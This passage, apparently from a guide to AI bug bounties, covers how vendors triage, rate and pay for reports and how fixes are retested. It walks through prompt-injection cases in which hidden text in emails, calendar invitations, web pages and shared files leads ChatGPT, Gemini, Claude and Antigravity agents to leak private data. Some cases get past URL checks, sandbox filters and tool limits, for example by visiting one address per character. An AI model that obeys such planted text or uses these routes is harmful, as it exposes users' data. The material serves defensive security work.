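FLARE-AI's compromise of six required fields and many optional ones suits both groups, but the required fields leave out how to reproduce the flaw and how often it works. They cover only who is reporting, the system, the date, and the flaw's type, description and impact. Someone who fills in only those six could send several vendors a report that none of them can test. Researchers who use FLARE-AI, or a seven-field form, should attach the full list.

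## How the vendor triages, rates and pays for a report

The sample report on Postbox Assistant gives the vendor's staff enough detail to repeat the newsletter attack. They then have to decide whether the attack is real, whether they already knew about it, how serious it is and how much to pay for it. A report can fail at any of these steps, and the researcher usually sees only the outcome.

| Step | Question for the vendor | In-house red team's part | What the researcher sees |
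|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Is the report complete, and is the product ours? | None | An acknowledgment, perhaps with a date for the next reply |
| Reproduction | Does the attack work? | Can help if a rerun needs internal logs or the model's full reasoning | Questions, or silence |
| Duplicate check | Did anyone find it earlier? | Its own past findings count as earlier | The word "duplicate", often without proof |
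| Routing | Does it belong to security or safety staff? | May take reports about how the model behaves | A new program or contact |
| Severity | How much harm could it do? | Can work out what else the attack could reach | A rating, sometimes with a reason |
| Payment | How much, if anything? | None | An amount or a refusal |

Vendors publish little about their red teams' role in triage, so the third column describes what such a team is equipped to do, which may differ from what a particular company's team does.

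### Is it real, and is it new?

Receiving a report is mostly clerical work, although Piao and colleagues found that only about two-thirds of the policies that mention AI commit to a response time. Reproducing the attack takes more judgment. If an attack works 65% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row is only about 1 in 190. Staff who see five failures should suspect that their setup differs from the researcher's, or that the product has changed since the report. For an attack that works 10% of the time, it would take about 50 failures in a row to justify the same suspicion.

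Checking for duplicate reports is harder for an assistant than for ordinary software, because it isn't obvious when two attacks exploit the same flaw. Two researchers may send different hostile emails that both leak data through an image. If blocking the image stops both attacks, the vendor has good reason to count them as one flaw and pay only the researcher who reported it first. An email that can leak data through either an image or a calendar invitation needs two repairs, so the researcher who reports it should say there are two channels.

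Aonan Guan, who had earlier earned bounties for stealing keys from coding tools, reported a flaw in Claude Code that Anthropic marked as a duplicate in 2026. Claude Code runs in a sandbox that lets it contact only approved sites. Guan found that the filter accepted an address ending in an approved name, but the operating system stopped reading the address partway through and connected to the attacker's server. According to SecurityWeek, the hole was open from October 2025 until a release in April 2026, around the time he reported it. That timing fits Anthropic's verdict, since a fix already in progress would have shipped then. But researchers usually can't see the earlier report, so they have to trust the vendor.

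Which team handles a report depends on whether the vendor regards the flaw as a security problem or a safety problem. Google's older rules distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature and need protections against large-scale misuse. A leak through prompt injection has elements of both. The model's tendency to follow a stranger's text is inherent in a feature that reads email, while the unrestricted link is a loophole. A report sent to the wrong team could stall because its staff see only the part of the problem they can't fix.

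OpenAI's two teams can pass reports to each other. At Google, a single panel now reviews all rewards and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security table, according to SecurityWeek, so researchers who report a flaw to Google shouldn't lose money because of how staff classified it.

### Rating one leak three ways

Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity table for AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing impact. An older Microsoft triage guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) now refers readers to the table.

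In Microsoft's table, a prompt injection is Critical if an attacker can use it, without user interaction, to take another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user. It is Important, one level lower, if the victim has to do something, such as click. If the attacker can only influence the assistant's answer, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately. Marta has to click the link, so the leak is Important.

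The rating also depends on which kind of flaw the vendor thinks it is. If an attacker gets another customer's messages out of a model just by questioning it, the table classifies the flaw as input extraction. The rating is then Important for confidential data and Low for general or public data. The prompt injection rows don't include data sensitivity. A researcher should explain how the hostile text reached the victim's assistant, because this determines which rows apply.

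Google rates a flaw by what the attack does and which product it affects. TechRadar describes eight categories of attack, labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The most serious, S1, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. Google also divides its products into three tiers. The flagship tier includes the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail. AI Studio and the coding agent Jules are in the standard tier, and most other AI integrations are in the "other" tier. If Marta used Gemini in Gmail, her case would be sensitive data exfiltration from a flagship product.

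The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) predates these assistants and covers all kinds of software. It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Its owner is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US nonprofit. The latest version is 4.0, but version 3.1 is easier to work through by hand. When a flaw affects only the component that contains it, the 3.1 formulas are:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

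$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact score is zero, so is the base score. The four exploitability values describe the attack's route (AV), its complexity (AC), the privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). The impact values describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A).

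The attack on Marta works over the internet (0.85), has low complexity (0.77) and requires no privileges (0.85), but she has to click (0.62). That gives an exploitability of about 2.84. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56) and nothing else is affected, so the impact is about 3.60. The sum is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, a Medium score.

Small changes to the attack affect the three ratings differently:

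| Version of the attack | Microsoft's table | Google's AI program | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta clicks a link that carries her bank details | Important | Data exfiltration, up to $15,000 | 6.5, Medium |
| An image sends them without a click | Critical | Data exfiltration, up to $15,000 | 7.5, High |
| She clicks the link, but in a minor product | Important | Data exfiltration, up to $10,000 | 6.5, Medium |
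| The email only makes her summary misleading | Content issue | Not eligible | 5.3, Medium |

Whether an attack requires a click affects Microsoft's rating and the CVSS score, but not Google's published category. Only Google's rating depends on which product is affected. The ratings differ most in the last row. Under CVSS, a misleading summary is a small loss of integrity, but both vendors leave it out of their security ratings.

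CVSS scores look more exact than they are. The scores for the image attack and the misleading summary assume that asking for a summary doesn't count as user interaction. A strict scorer could count it, which would put the image attack back at 6.5 and the misleading summary at 4.3. For Marta's original case, a scorer who thinks the flaw is in the assistant and the damage is in a separate system, the mailbox, has to use a different formula, which gives 7.4. A scorer who rates the attack as highly complex because it depends on luck gets 5.3. Version 4.0 removes some of this ambiguity by distinguishing ordinary use from deliberate actions such as clicking, and by scoring damage to other systems separately.

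None of the three explicitly accounts for the reproduction rate, though it is among the most important facts in a report. Microsoft considers ease of exploitation as well as the table, and Google's policy refers to a probability assessment, so both leave staff some room to take the rate into account. But a researcher can't tell from the published ratings how much lower an attack that works 20% of the time would be rated than one that works 90% of the time.

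For data leaks, Microsoft's table is probably the most useful of the three, since anyone can check whether the victim had to click. CVSS is more useful to customers comparing flaws from many companies. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings, but that safety findings need something specific to each customer. Intigriti has a commercial interest in the question because it runs bug bounties for such customers, but the misleading summary supports its point. The base score would be the same for a wrong summary of a newsletter, which does little harm, and a wrong summary of a patient's allergies, which could kill someone.

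### What a leak pays

Google's amounts date from the launch of its AI program in October 2025, and OpenAI's from the launch of its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Google's amounts for smaller flaws come from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

| Program | Flaw | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google, flagship product | Change to a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
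| Google, standard product | Change to a victim's account or data | $15,000 |
| Google, flagship or standard product | Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 |
| Google, other product | Sensitive data exfiltration | $10,000 |
| Google | Help with phishing, or theft of a model | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | High-severity safety flaw | $7,500 |

Google then adjusts the base reward for the quality and novelty of the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that these multipliers can raise the top reward of $20,000 to $30,000, so together they add at most half. If Marta's leak earned the full base of $15,000 and the largest multiplier, its finder would receive:

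$$\$15{,}000 \times 1.5 = \$22{,}500$$

That is the maximum, and most reports would probably earn less. Hiding data in a link's address is an old technique, so this report is unlikely to earn the novelty part of the bonus. The panel could also set the base reward below its maximum because the attack requires a click. Before these rates existed, reports at Google's Tokyo event earned an average of about $5,700 each.

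The multiplier can make up for a less important product. An excellent report of a leak in an "other"-tier product could earn up to $15,000, as much as an ordinary report of the worst leak in Gmail. A researcher could therefore gain more by spending another afternoon on the evidence than by looking for the same flaw in a better-known product.

According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity flaws if the report includes clear steps to fix or mitigate them, and it sets each amount at its own discretion. Its maximum is half of Google's for a comparable leak. Piao and colleagues found that of 33 vendor programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

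### Known issues in Google Antigravity

When it first extended its reward program to generative AI, Google (2023) ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about. Researchers ran into this rule soon after Google released Antigravity, an AI code editor, in November 2025.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that starts with a developer asking for help with an online integration guide. Hidden text in the guide told the agent to collect code and access keys from the developer's files and open a web page whose address contained them. Antigravity blocked direct access to the file with the keys, but the agent read it with a terminal command. Antigravity also restricted the sites its browser could visit, but the default list of permitted sites included webhook.site, a free service where an attacker could open a page and see the requests sent to it.

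Google listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as known issues, which made them ineligible for a reward, and said it was working on fixes (Willison (2025) links to the list). PromptArmor says Google's approach was to include a disclaimer about the risks. Another researcher reported a leak through images and said Google had flagged the report as "intended behavior". That label is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that it was working on fixes.

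Johann Rehberger complained that the flaws were old. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, another AI code editor, whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he writes that he had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, including leaks through images and through a tool that fetches web pages. He also writes that Google started documenting the issues publicly only after researchers began to report them, and he guesses that the launch caught Google's security team off guard.

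Google's rule against paying for flaws on its list is reasonable if researchers can read the list before they start work. During the first week of a launch, several people are likely to report the same inherited flaw, and paying all of them would give Google no new information. But anyone who tested Antigravity before the list appeared could not have known that the work would earn nothing. Google could have avoided most of the resentment by paying the first person to report each flaw until the list was public.

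The "known issue" label also covered too much. An agent's tendency to obey hidden text may take years to fix, but the permitted-sites list was an ordinary setting, much like the lapsed domain in Salesforce's case. If a vendor gives both the same label, the list may stay unfixed until the harder problem is solved, even though someone could correct it in an afternoon.

Other vendors have varied in how they handle similar leaks. In January 2026, a planted email made the email app Superhuman send the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's Google Form through an image address. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison credits Superhuman with treating the report as a high-priority incident and issuing a fix. Cursor's reply to a 2025 report was closer to Google's. The security company Zenity had shown that a hostile support ticket could make Cursor's agent send out a developer's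 access token. Cursor called this a "known issue" and advised users to review each MCP server before installing it. That advice is sensible, but it leaves users to spot danger in text that a stranger can write at any time.

A vendor may also accept the facts of a report but deny that there is a flaw. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarize a web page. Anthropic told him that the agent was working as designed.

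### The Claude leak that Anthropic had already found

Google listed its known issues on a public page, though it did so late, but in July 2026 Anthropic paid no bounty for Ayush Paul's attack on Claude because, according to Willison (2026), it said it had already identified the problem internally. The attack made Claude spell out private details by choosing which links to follow. Paul's site extracted the user's name, home city and employer, and showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder to spot.

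Anthropic has a fair argument for not paying. A bounty is payment for information, and the company says it already had this information. If it rewarded reports of flaws its own staff had already found, it would pay for the same discovery twice, once in salaries and once in bounties.

Researchers can't verify a vendor's claim that it already knew about a flaw. Paul's attack worked when he tried it, so users were exposed whether or not an internal ticket existed. Anthropic also learned from his report that an outsider had found the hole without access to the source code or logs, and that a criminal might do the same. Its own team could not have shown this. That is a good reason to speed up the fix, and arguably to pay something for the report.

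A vendor that says it already knew about a flaw could make that claim easier to believe, without revealing much, by showing the researcher the date and title of the internal ticket. If even the title is too sensitive, the vendor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each internal finding when it records it. This short code reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone confirm later that the text existed on that date. The vendor could also pay a small fixed sum for any valid report of a flaw that is still open. This would cost more as reports increased, but it would give the vendor a reason to fix known flaws quickly.

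Disputes like Paul's will probably become more common as in-house red teams automate their work. A program that generates thousands of attacks on an assistant will find many of the flaws that outsiders find, and the vendor may take months to fix them all. Outside researchers would then risk reporting flaws that are already on the vendor's private list. Some may decide to publish immediately instead of reporting, which would leave users worse off.

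### Reports written by AI

Researchers have automated their work too, and vendors now receive more reports, many of them poor. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes a surge in submissions as AI tools made it easy to analyze code and write detailed reports, often about flaws of little use to an attacker. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared program that pays for flaws in widely used software, has temporarily stopped taking reports.

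A convincing false report takes a minute to generate and may take a triage engineer an hour or more to disprove. False reports also delay honest researchers, whose reports wait in the same queue.

In spring 2026 Google changed its rewards for Android and Chrome. It now prefers short, reproducible reports with clear proof, and gives extra consideration to those that suggest a fix. It raised its top reward for an attack on the Titan M security chip that needs no user interaction from $1 million to $1.5 million, and cut many smaller rewards. Researchers pointed out that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size, according to SecurityWeek. Google responded that individual payments may fall but that it expects its 2026 total to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

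A few very large rewards can raise the total while most researchers earn less. The change favors specialists who can spend months on one difficult target, and it gives newcomers less reason to report minor flaws in Chrome. The announcement covered Android and Chrome, so it didn't change the amounts in the AI program, but Google could apply the same reasoning there. The most likely rewards to be cut would be those for leaks that anyone can find by pasting a standard hostile email into a test mailbox.

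Vendors can also ask for better evidence. Google's AI program requires reporters to verify their findings and show a clear threat in plain language. Google also plans to release special versions of Chrome in which researchers can demonstrate certain memory flaws. An assistant's vendor could adapt this idea by giving researchers a test mailbox containing a secret value that only the vendor knows. A report with the right value would prove that the mailbox had leaked, since an AI tool that had hallucinated a flaw could not guess the value. Software could check it before any engineer read the report.

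A ban on AI-assisted reports would be a mistake, because Cato's researchers used AI agents to find ReLeak. Some policies instead require researchers to disclose that they used AI to write the report. This can help triage staff decide what to check first, but people who send invented flaws in bulk are the least likely to comply. A researcher who used AI should say so and attach the server log, which shows that the data arrived, whoever wrote the report.

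## Building the fix and testing it again

After a vendor has accepted and rated a report, its engineers decide what to repair. The hostile email in the report is only one example of the problem, and a fix that stops just that email leaves attackers free to write another. For example, OpenAI marked a data leak in ChatGPT as resolved on 3 September 2025. Twenty-three days later, the company that found the leak reported a new attack that stole the same kind of data by a slightly different route.

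### From one report to a set of tests

In the sample report on Postbox Assistant, a stranger's email gets the assistant to put an account number into a link. The engineers and the in-house red team can first reproduce that attack, then change one thing at a time to see how far the problem extends.

| What to change | In the report | Other cases to test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Body of an email | Calendar invitation, file name, shared document | Gemini obeyed text in the title of an invitation |
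| Data | A number in an older email | Contacts, chat history, the assistant's memory | One attack on ChatGPT collected addresses from the inbox |
| Way out | A link | Image, file, calendar event, choice among several addresses | Gemini copied private meetings into an event the attacker could read |
| App | Web version | Phone and desktop versions | ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps once lacked its link check |
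| Duration | One conversation | Instructions that stay in memory and act later | A shared file planted lasting rules in ChatGPT's memory |

Five entry points, four user requests, four kinds of data, six ways out and three apps make 1,440 combinations to test. At two minutes a try, 60 tries of each would take one person about 2,900 hours, so programs have to do most of the testing. The team can also read the code and drop combinations that make no difference. If every link in all three apps passes through the same software, the team only needs to test that software thoroughly once.

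The test set also needs harmless emails, because an assistant that refused to summarize any newsletter would pass every attack test but be useless to Marta.

### Choosing where to act

Engineers can interrupt an attack at several points, and each kind of fix has a different weakness.

| Fix | What it stops | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the exfiltration channel | Theft by that route, whatever the email says | Some legitimate links, images or pages stop working | Theft by another route, and harm that needs no way out |
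| Limit which tools can work together | Chains such as reading a stranger's text and then opening an app | Useful tasks that need both steps | Harm within a single permitted tool |
| Ask the user to confirm | Actions the user notices and refuses | Interruptions | Actions the user approves out of habit or the vendor exempts |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Hidden text and familiar wordings | Harmless messages blocked by mistake, more computing | New wordings |
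| Retrain the model | Some attacks on every route | Time, and perhaps more refusals of harmless requests | The attacks that still work some of the time |

Closing the channel is usually the best first step against a data leak because it doesn't rely on the model's judgment. If the software refuses to load images from unknown addresses, it doesn't matter how persuasive the hostile email is. Finding all the channels is difficult, though. PromptArmor notes that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram often fetch a linked page automatically to show a preview, so an assistant that replies there can leak data through a link nobody clicks. A vendor that tested links only in its own web app would rate the same leak as needing a click.

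Limits on tools work best when they target the path from reading outside data to taking action. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, recommends giving an assistant separate permissions for reading and acting. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini, proposes requiring the user's approval before an assistant that has read outside data can launch another tool. Either rule would disrupt some ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to read an invitation and look up the route.

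Asking the user to confirm keeps such tasks possible, but any exemption from confirmation can create a security hole. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and the inbox displayed those messages in a way that could leak data through images (Willison, 2026). Users who see a confirmation box ten times a day may also stop reading it. It helps if the box appears only for actions that matter and shows exactly what data will be sent and where.

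Filters are easy to add, but attackers can easily get around them. Radware notes that hostile database commands follow a limited set of patterns, while people can write the same hostile request to an assistant in endless ways. Removing invisible text from emails is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but an attacker can write the instructions in visible text instead. The LLMail-Inject contest showed that persistent attackers can often beat a text classifier.

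Nassi and colleagues suggest a cleverer filter that compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside content. If the assistant would open a browser after reading an email but not otherwise, the software asks the user first. This should catch attacks with new wording because it checks the assistant's behavior instead of the text. The filter roughly doubles the computing, and it would raise false alarms whenever a user wants the assistant to act on an email, for example by booking a meeting that a colleague proposes.

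Retraining is slower than the other fixes and never quite finished, but it can help where they can't. In one of the ChatGPT cases below, attackers could alter a user's stored medical history so that the assistant gave harmful advice. Closing a channel that leaks data would not have helped, because no data left the system.

For a leak like Marta's, it makes sense to first block the link within days, then add a confirmation step for whatever the block can't cover, and then pass the hostile emails to the people who train the model.

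### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ShadowLeak was an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses for up to half an hour and writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and ask it to research their inbox. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes the attacker's email, which had the subject line "Restructuring Package – Action Items" and contained instructions in white text. The instructions told the agent to find the employee's full name and address in the mailbox and open a URL containing both.

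In earlier attacks, the user's own browser usually made the request that leaked the data. Here the agent made it from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer had no network traffic to inspect. Radware says it saw no sign that criminals had used the flaw, but the best place to look for such signs is OpenAI's logs, which Radware can't see.

A simple version of the attack worked about half the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that the researchers raised the success rate to 100% by refining the instructions. They reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version the next day. According to their timeline, quoted in Paganini's *ShadowLeak* (2025), OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling them and marked it resolved on 3 September.

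OpenAI's fix stopped ChatGPT from changing URLs. It could open a URL exactly as received, but would not add anything to the end, even if instructed to. This blocked the method that ShadowLeak and many earlier leaks had used, because an attacker can't know a victim's home address in advance and include it in a link.

On 26 September Radware reported a way around the rule, which it later published in *ZombieAgent*. The hostile email now contained a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT found the private data and opened the addresses in the order that spelled it out. This didn't break OpenAI's rule, because ChatGPT never altered an address. The attacker then read the data from the sequence of visits in the server's log.

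ZombieAgent also got around a limit on ChatGPT's tools. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a conversation after it had used connected services such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and connected services afterward. A file that the user shared could make ChatGPT save two rules in its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message, and the second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The user had to share the file only once, and the leak continued in every new conversation. In another version, the attacker's server collected addresses from the victim's inbox and sent the same hostile email to each one.

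| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent, and Bugcrowd asks for details the same day |
| 29 September | Radware sends a version that worked in all its tests |
| 30 September | Bugcrowd reproduces the attack and forwards it to OpenAI |
| 28 October | Bugcrowd contacts OpenAI again after Radware asks about progress |
| 16 December | OpenAI fixes the flaw |

Bugcrowd confirmed the attack within four days, but OpenAI took another 77 days to fix it, compared with about seven weeks for ShadowLeak. Perhaps the second fix was harder because it needed a new way to judge links. The press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* says that ChatGPT can no longer freely open links from emails, and that one way for a link to qualify is to appear in a well-known public index.

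OpenAI's red team could have anticipated this variant, because in 2023, two years before the first fix, Johann Rehberger had described the idea of using one address per letter. The August fix dealt with how ShadowLeak had put the data into the address. A stricter requirement would have been that an attacker can learn nothing about the user from the server's log, and testing for that would have meant considering the order in which the assistant visited addresses. Other vendors could have learned from the case too. Six months after Radware published ZombieAgent, Ayush Paul showed that Claude could spell out a user's name through the links it chose.

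### OpenAI's link check

In January 2026, OpenAI described its current defense in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. A crawler, a program that explores the web much as a search engine does, records public web addresses without access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to open an address on its own, the software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If so, ChatGPT can load it. Otherwise, the software has ChatGPT try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

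An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. In Marta's case, the "read more" link would include her bank details, so no crawler would have seen it, and she would get a warning before it opened.

Many vendors have used lists of trusted sites instead. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on them because a trusted site may forward visitors to an untrusted one, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's own experience supports the first reason. The security company Tenable (2025) got past OpenAI's earlier check, url_safe, which dates from December 2023, after noticing that it always allowed addresses on bing.com. Rehberger had reported other bypasses in October 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

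In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. He notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper the main gap: an attacker can still leak data one character at a time, using a separate address for each letter or digit, if the crawler has already recorded those addresses. Anyone with a reasonably large blog probably has 36 pages in the index, enough for the alphabet and ten digits.

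The check relies on public addresses containing no private data, but an agent can still leak data through its choice of which addresses to open. Choosing one of *N* pages can transmit up to log₂ *N* bits, and an eight-digit account number takes about 26.6 bits. With ten pages, one per digit, the agent needs eight page visits to send the number. With 10,000 pages, one per four-digit group, it needs only two. Rehberger similarly warns that an attacker could use thousands of addresses as a larger vocabulary.

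He proposes that the agent not fetch the same address twice in a session, or that the software keep a copy of the page for a few minutes so that a second request never reaches the attacker's server. The log would then lack repeated letters. This would hinder a simple version of the attack, but ZombieAgent already avoided repeats by using a separate address for each letter in each position. A ten-character secret needs 360 such addresses, so the rule would force attackers to get more pages into the index. Limiting how many pages an agent can open on one unfamiliar site during a task might do more, although an agent researching a small company's website would also hit the limit.

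Rehberger also worries that developers who build a new feature may not know about the check and may leave it out, as happened with the macOS and iOS apps. He has often seen this problem in his own work. An in-house red team is well placed to catch it because it can look up which features fetch web pages and try the same forbidden link in each one.

OpenAI says the check prevents only quiet leaks through the address itself. It does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop prompt injection, so a hostile email can still get ChatGPT to give Marta a false summary.

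### The calendar attacks on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistants mostly through calendar invitations. By default, a stranger's invitation can appear in a user's calendar without the user accepting it. The researchers put instructions in the invitation's title, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events. The instructions told Gemini to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as a thank-you, and then act.

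The wait helped the attack get past one of Gemini's protections. Gemini uses a separate agent for each service, and these agents can't start one another. But the calendar agent passed the invitation's title to the central planning model, which could start any agent. This let an invitation make Gemini open the windows of a test apartment, turn on a boiler and start a Zoom call that filmed the user. The attack also leaked the titles of six meetings by opening a web address on the user's phone.

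The researchers used only their own accounts and reported the attacks on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met with them in March. It then extended the prompts that ask users to approve sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links, and added classifiers that look for hostile instructions. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video.

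#### How much the fixes reduced the risk

According to the paper's abstract, the risk could fall "to Very Low-Medium" with mitigations deployed. The researchers estimated this without rerunning their attacks against a repaired Gemini. They also rated defenses they had proposed themselves, such as comparing behavior with and without outside content, and these only partly overlap with the ones Google built.

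They estimated the likelihood of an attack by scoring six factors from 0 to 3 and taking the average. Without defenses, the typical attack scores 2.5, which counts as very likely. With all the proposed defenses, they assumed that an attacker would need advanced expertise in AI (1), a cluster of graphics processors (1), detailed knowledge of the defenses (0) and months of preparation (0). The attack could still happen at any time (3) and would still rely on a common user request (2):

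$$\frac{1+1+0+0+3+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

An average below 1.2 counts as unlikely, so the result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the attacker needed only an ordinary laptop, the equipment score would be 3 and the average would be 1.5, or moderately likely. Under the paper's risk matrix, the six threats rated medium would then be high. Contestants in LLMail-Inject got past several combined defenses without such a cluster, though they knew how each one worked.

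Another figure in the paper doesn't match its table. Nassi and colleagues write that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the table puts 10 of its 14 threats in that range (four critical, two very high and four high), which is 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since the table gives two entry routes for it, and 11 out of 15 is 73%. The difference is small, and either figure describes only the attacks the researchers chose to include.

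Google says it tested its repairs by rerunning the original prompts and scenarios "along with numerous variations" and that its defenses held. It didn't say how many attempts or variations it ran, so outsiders can't tell how low the success rate fell.

#### Miggo's route

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described another calendar attack on Gemini. The Hacker News reported that the instructions this time were in the description of an invitation. When the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini summarized the user's private meetings for a day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. The flaw was gone by the time Miggo published its findings.

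Google's link detection didn't help because the data never left through a link. Google had said its confirmation prompts covered risky operations on data in its office apps. But Miggo says the victim took no direct action, so Google either didn't treat creating an event as risky or had a gap in the prompts.

Nassi and colleagues had already shown that an invitation could make Gemini add events to a calendar. They rated the effect on privacy as negligible because they were thinking of a user who turns up for a meeting that doesn't exist. Nobody seems to have asked who else could read the new event. Tests based on their report could have caught Miggo's attack if they had covered every place where Gemini can write something that another person can see.

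### Attacking the product automatically

In-house red teams use automation to test more variations of an attack than people could write. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, refines its injections in a simulator. Google's statement describes its retest of the calendar attacks as part of an extensive internal testing program, but doesn't specify whether people or software wrote the variations.

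An outside report can feed this work in several ways. The hostile text gives the program a starting point that already works on the real product. The steps show which user request triggers it, and the exfiltration channel becomes a rule for the simulator to watch. A team could handle the Postbox report like this:

1. Rebuild the attack in a test account, with a new invented account number for each run and a test server in place of the researcher's.
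2. Have a program reword the email, move the text to other entry points and try other channels.
3. Count how often the test server learns the number.
4. Use some of the successful attacks to build the fix and to train the model.
5. Keep the rest hidden from the people building the fix, and use them only for the retest.

Step 5 matters because a model can learn to resist the particular emails in its training data without resisting similar ones. A retest with those same emails would then make the fix look better than it is.

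The count in step 3 is harder than it sounds because a program that searches the server's log for the account number would have missed ZombieAgent, where no single address contained the data. A better test runs the attack many times with each of two different numbers and checks whether the logs differ between the two groups. It needs many runs because an agent doesn't visit exactly the same pages each time. If an observer can tell from the log which number was in the mailbox, something has leaked, however the attacker encoded it.

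Automated attacks can also miss what the simulator leaves out. If the simulated calendar has no second user who can view the victim's events, automated attacks won't find Miggo's attack, however long they run. Outside reports are especially valuable here because they can reveal a channel that the company's own team hadn't thought to include. Researchers can help by naming the channel prominently and listing any others they suspect.

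### What a retest shows

Suppose the vendor's staff repeat the Postbox attack 60 times after the fix, and the account number never arrives. The true success rate could still be above zero. A common way to express this is to find the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time. For *n* failures in a row, that rate is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 60 tries, the upper limit is about 4.9%. The Wilson interval used for the original report gives a slightly more cautious limit of about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick, close estimate.

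An attacker can keep trying, so the table also shows the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries if the true success rate equals the limit.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634). A vendor that relies on the model to resist the attack therefore needs to test it hundreds or thousands of times before it can claim the risk is low, which is practical only with automation.

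A clean retest means more if the attack originally succeeded often. The Postbox attack worked in 65 out of 100 attempts, so 60 failures in a row would be overwhelming evidence that something had changed. If an attack had worked only 2% of the time, 60 failures in a row would happen about 30% of the time even without a fix.

Repeating one email also tests only that email. If a fix blocks 98 of 100 possible wordings, including the original, but the other two still work every time, 60 tries of the original would find nothing. Trying 60 of the 100 wordings once each, chosen at random, would find at least one of the two that work about 84% of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which a random sample doesn't reproduce. In LLMail-Inject, it took hundreds of submissions on average to get past the LLM judge, so a similar defense could easily pass a 60-try retest and still fail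 later.

These statistics apply mainly to fixes that depend on the model or on a classifier. When ordinary code blocks a link, the same link gets the same result every time, so there is little point in trying it 60 times. The engineers should instead try different kinds of links in every app, including links that redirect and links in unusual formats, like the one Microsoft's link removal missed in EchoLeak. A bug in such a rule also tends to be easier to repair, because the engineers can see exactly which case the code got wrong.

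The staff should run the harmless emails at the same time and report both results. If a filter wrongly blocks one email in 200, someone who receives 100 a day will lose one every other day and may switch the filter off.

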